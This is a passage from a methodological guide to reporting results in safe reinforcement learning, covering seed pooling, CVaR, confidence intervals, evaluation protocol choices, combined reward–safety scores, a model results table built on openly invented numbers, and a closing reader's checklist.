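Pooling episodes from several training seeds hides differences between the resulting policies. If four of five policies never violate the constraint and the fifth violates it in 20% of episodes, the pooled rate is 4%, which is within a limit of 5%. But a team that trains and deploys one policy has a one-in-five chance of getting one that exceeds the limit.

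With CVaR, the result also depends on whether it is calculated for each policy and then averaged, or calculated once over the pooled episodes. Suppose four policies have a cost of 10 in every episode and a fifth has a cost of 60. The average of the five CVaRs is 20, which meets a limit of 25. The CVaR of the pooled episodes is 60, because the worst tenth of episodes all come from the fifth policy. Reporting that four of the five policies meet the limit avoids both distortions.

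Pooling also makes intervals too narrow. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested whether a pretrained image-and-text model could make driving policies safer by adding a bonus to the reward. In the hardest setting of the MetaDrive simulator, they trained ten policies with the bonus and ten with plain PPO-Lagrangian, then ran each for 50 episodes. The cost exceeded four times the budget in 31.6% of episodes without the bonus and 19.4% with it.

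Tetteh and Fleming calculated a 95% interval for the reduction by resampling whole seeds. They drew ten seeds with replacement for each method, recomputed the difference, repeated this 10,000 times and kept the middle 95% of the results. Their interval is 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. This is nearly twice as wide as the interval from treating the 500 episodes per method as independent, which is 6.9 to 17.5 points.

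The wider interval is more believable because two sets of policies trained with the same settings differed by 11.5 points on the four seeds they shared, almost as much as the 12.2-point effect under study. Tetteh and Fleming therefore trust the direction of the effect but not its size.

With very few seeds, some tests can't produce a small p-value, however large the difference between methods. In an exact permutation test, the p-value is the fraction of all possible divisions of the seeds into two groups that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Three seeds per method allow only 20 divisions, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. Five seeds per method allow 252, which lowers the minimum to about 0.004.

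The seed experiment by Tomilin and colleagues can help researchers decide how many seeds to use. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks, and measured the half-width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the mean. The half-width averaged about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds it was around 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a method is stable.

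Extra episodes can't replace seeds. With $K$ seeds and $n$ episodes each, the standard error of a method's mean cost is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{seeds}}^2}{K} + \frac{s_{\text{episodes}}^2}{Kn}}.$$

Suppose the policies' true means have a standard deviation of 10, and the episodes of any one policy have a standard deviation of 40. Three seeds with 1,000 episodes each give a standard error of 5.8, while ten seeds with 100 episodes each give 3.4 with a third as many episodes in total. Running 1,000 episodes for each of the ten seeds lowers the standard error only to 3.2, though the extra episodes still help to judge each policy separately.

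In their study of worst episodes, Tetteh and Fleming call a method safe on a task only if every seed passes. Under this rule, testing a method on more seeds makes it less likely to be called safe. If each run has an 80% chance of passing, all the runs pass 51% of the time with three seeds, but only 11% of the time with ten. Among the four velocity tasks, OQ-SAC failed the rule only on Walker2d, the only one where it was tested on five seeds instead of three.

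The share of seeds that pass doesn't have this bias, but it needs a confidence interval too. If a method passes on three out of three seeds, its true pass rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. If it passes on ten out of ten, the lower bound is 74%.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has one of the better protocols. It runs each method with ten seeds, uses ten-episode tests to select one saved version of the policy per seed, and then runs that version for 1,000 episodes. The separate final test matters because a policy that fails in 5% of episodes has a 60% chance of completing ten without a failure. The paper reports the lowest safety rate of any seed, the largest violation in any episode, and interquartile means, which average the middle half of the seeds. Interquartile means summarize task performance reasonably well but safety poorly, because they leave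 out the worst seeds.

### Choices that change the verdict

**Sampled or deterministic actions.** Most training algorithms need a policy that acts partly at random, but researchers often switch the randomness off for testing. This can change the result completely under an expected-cost constraint. *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the best policy under a binding cost limit as deterministic except in one state, where it chooses randomly between two actions.

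Suppose a policy reaches a junction where it takes a shortcut, at a cost of 40, in 60% of episodes and a detour with no cost in the rest. Its mean cost is 24, within a limit of 25. If the test always uses the more likely action, the policy takes the shortcut in every episode and its mean cost is 40, which exceeds the limit. If the policy instead takes the shortcut in 40% of episodes, its mean cost is 16, but the same test gives a cost of zero.

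*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses the effect of switching off a policy's randomness, assuming that small changes in the policy's parameters have small effects on its reward and cost. That assumption fails at the junction, where a tiny change can switch the robot to the other route. A test should use the same kind of action, random or deterministic, as the deployed system will.

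Costs logged during training, unlike those from a final test, come from a series of changing policies, so the result can depend on how many rounds are averaged. On a simulated racing task with a cost budget of 25, three of the five runs in one group by Tetteh and Fleming were within budget in the last round of training. All five were within budget when their costs were averaged over the last ten rounds.

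Training logs can also be misleading about the return. In Tetteh and Fleming's other study, one run on the Ant task logged a return of 2,715 about two thirds of the way through training. The final policy, tested with deterministic actions, had a return of −628. The policy's worst-tenth cost was only 6.1, so a table showing only costs would have made it look successful.

**Fixed or random layouts.** If nothing is random, every test episode is the same, so the $3/n$ rule doesn't apply. Random layouts avoid this, but the experimenter should check that they are new. For the driving tests, Tetteh and Fleming asked for scenarios numbered from 10,000 upwards, but the software mapped these numbers back to the 10,000 training scenarios. Traffic also varied between visits to the same scenario, and a simulator that ran several episodes in a row carried over information from one to the next.

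The new protocol used fixed traffic and started a new simulator for each episode. Before this change, the bonus had appeared to reduce the rate of very costly episodes in the medium setting from 41% to 26%. Under the new protocol, the rate was 26% without the bonus and 28% with it. The policies had also changed, so the protocol may not explain the whole reversal. Testing every method on the same list of new layouts makes a comparison more precise, because no method gets an easier set by luck.

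**Violations during training.** These matter if the agent learns on real equipment, and much less if it learns in simulation. Tomilin and colleagues measure them by averaging the excess over the budget across all of training and dividing by the budget:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\bigl(\hat C(t)-d,\ 0\bigr)\,dt.$$

Here $\hat C(t)$ is the mean episode cost of the policy after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0.5 means the excess averaged half the budget. PPO-PID scored lower than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either went over budget, although the two looked similar at the end of training. Because the measure depends on mean costs, it can miss rare high-cost episodes.

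A robot can avoid most collisions by hardly moving. In the hardest driving setting, 28.6% of episodes with the bonus had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian, so part of the gain in safety may come from driving less. The pattern is clearer in the racing task, where none of 1,000 test episodes completed even the first of seven stages and the methods that travelled furthest had the highest costs. A results table should therefore include a measure of whether the agent completed its task, such as the share of deliveries made.

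### Scores that combine reward and safety

A single score makes ranking easy, but it contains a decision about how much reward a unit of safety is worth. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, score each method against SAC trained without constraints:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{percentage reduction in cost}}{\text{percentage reduction in reward}}.$$

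They treat a higher ratio as a more efficient trade. These invented results for a budget of 25 show how it can mislead:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Reward reduction | Cost reduction | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 20 | 100 | – | – | – |
| P | 19.8 | 95 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Q | 16 | 20 | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| R | 22 | 10 | −10% | 90% | −9 |

P has the highest ratio because it changes almost nothing, but its cost is still nearly four times the budget. R has more reward and less cost than every other method, but it has the lowest ratio because its reward increased, which makes the reward reduction negative.

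The ratio, like the "safe reward" of Wagner and colleagues, depends on where zero is on the reward scale. On one task in the paper, the unconstrained agent had a reward of only 1.50. Adding 100 to every return would leave the order of the methods unchanged but multiply every ratio by about 68, so ratios from different tasks aren't comparable.

Papadopoulos and Vouros also compute a "robust" ratio, which first adds one standard deviation to each mean cost and subtracts one from each mean reward. On the task SafetyCarButton1, this reverses the order of the top two methods. The baseline SAC-GAIL ranks first on the ordinary ratio, with 0.68 to 0.64 for their own method, SafeQIL, but SafeQIL ranks first on the robust ratio, with 0.39 to 0.34 for SAC-GAIL. They choose SafeQIL because of its robust ratio.

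The results don't support a firm choice between SafeQIL and SAC-GAIL. SafeQIL's mean cost was 70 with a standard deviation of 73 over three seeds, and SAC-GAIL's was 98 with a standard deviation of 82. Their rewards were −3.8 and 0.1, compared with 19.5 for unconstrained SAC, so neither had learned to do the task well.

Some scores depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Tomilin and colleagues measure how quickly a method learns by dividing its average reward during training by the best final reward of any constrained method on that task. Adding a constrained method with twice the best final reward would halve every existing score on that task. These scores are useful only when reported with the separate rewards and costs.

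### A model results table

The table below uses invented results for the delivery robot, which may exceed a cost of 25 on at most 5% of trips. It shows one training threshold for each of three definitions of safety, with ten new seeds per column and 1,000 test trips per seed. Every policy is tested with sampled actions on the same new layouts. A seed passes if at most 38 of its 1,000 trips exceed a cost of 25, since that puts the 95% upper bound on its rate of such trips below 5%. Square brackets contain 95% intervals across seeds.

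| Result | Mean cost at most 5.7 | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ at most 35 | Never above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seeds that pass the 5% requirement** | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Trips above 25, average of seeds | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Trips above 25, worst seed | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| Return | 41.0 [38.2, 43.8] | 39.5 [37.6, 41.4] | 31.2 [28.0, 34.4] |
| Deliveries completed | 96% | 95% | 81% |
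| Mean cost | 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$, average of seeds | 66 | 33 | 17 |
| Seeds that met their own training limit in the test | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Training trips above 25 | 18% | 12% | 6% |

The intervals for the return use the ten per-seed means. The multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because ten values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. It rises to 2.78 with five seeds and 4.30 with three.

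The CVaR method looks like the best choice because its reward is about the same as the mean-cost method's and more of its seeds pass, eight compared with five. But the evidence that it is more reliable is weak, since two equally reliable methods would show a gap at least this large about 17% of the time by chance. The evidence is much stronger for the gap between ten passes and five, which would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

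The almost-sure method was trained to keep the cost from ever exceeding 20. It fails that limit with eight seeds, but the limit is strict enough that the method still meets the operator's requirement with every seed. The method is therefore safe for this operator, but the experiment doesn't show how much an almost-sure constraint would reduce reward if training fully enforced it.

An operator who can test policies before using them may not need a method whose policies always pass. The operator could train several policies with the CVaR method and deploy one that passes, which would keep most of the reward. The chosen policy should then be tested again on new trips, because one of several candidates may have passed by luck.

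### A reader's checklist

1. How many test episodes did each policy get? Multiply by $\alpha$ to find how many of them a CVaR estimate uses.
2. If the paper reports no violations, is $3/n$ low enough for the application?
3. Does the number after "±" describe variation across seeds or across episodes, and is it a standard deviation or a confidence interval?
4. How many seeds were there, and how many met the limit separately?
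5. Did the final test use different episodes from the ones that selected the policy or its settings?
6. Did the test use the same kind of actions, sampled or deterministic, as the real system would?
7. Were the layouts new to the agent, and did every method face the same ones?
8. Do the costs come from finished policies or from training logs? If the agent would learn on real equipment, does the paper also count violations during training?
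9. Would a robot that stood still do well in the table?
10. If there is a combined score, does its winner also look best when reward and cost are read separately?
11. Is the gap between the top two methods larger than the gap between two sets of runs of the same method?
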